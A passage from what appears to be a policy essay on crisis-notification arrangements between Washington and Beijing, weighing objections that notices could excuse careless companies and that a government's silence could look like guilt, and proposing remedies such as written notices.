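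A company might take fewer precautions if it expected diplomats to smooth over any incident. China has a similar complaint about safety rules at sea, which, in a phrase that Shoker and colleagues quote, normalise "increasingly brazen behavior". To reduce this risk, a notice should not excuse the company. It would still pay for the damage and face penalties at home, and repeated accidents would be discussed at the next review. Nobody has tested whether that would be enough, and heavy penalties could tempt a company to hide an incident instead.

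*Silence would look like guilt.* This is the most awkward objection, because it gets stronger as reporting improves. In the calculation above, a refusal to share records would raise the estimated chance of a deliberate attack from 50 to 80 per cent. If innocent governments shared their records only half the time, the same refusal would raise it to about 62 per cent. A channel that usually carried honest reports would make silence more dangerous for an innocent government. In the invented case, Washington has nothing to report until hour 9 because nobody there knows anything.

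The two governments could reduce the danger by agreeing to draw no conclusions from silence until one of them has asked a question. After that, an acknowledgment and a first reply would show that someone was looking into the incident. If a day passed without either, suspicion would be reasonable, although Beijing has often ignored American calls because it was angry. Washington should therefore send its notices in writing, so that they arrive even when Beijing won't answer the telephone.
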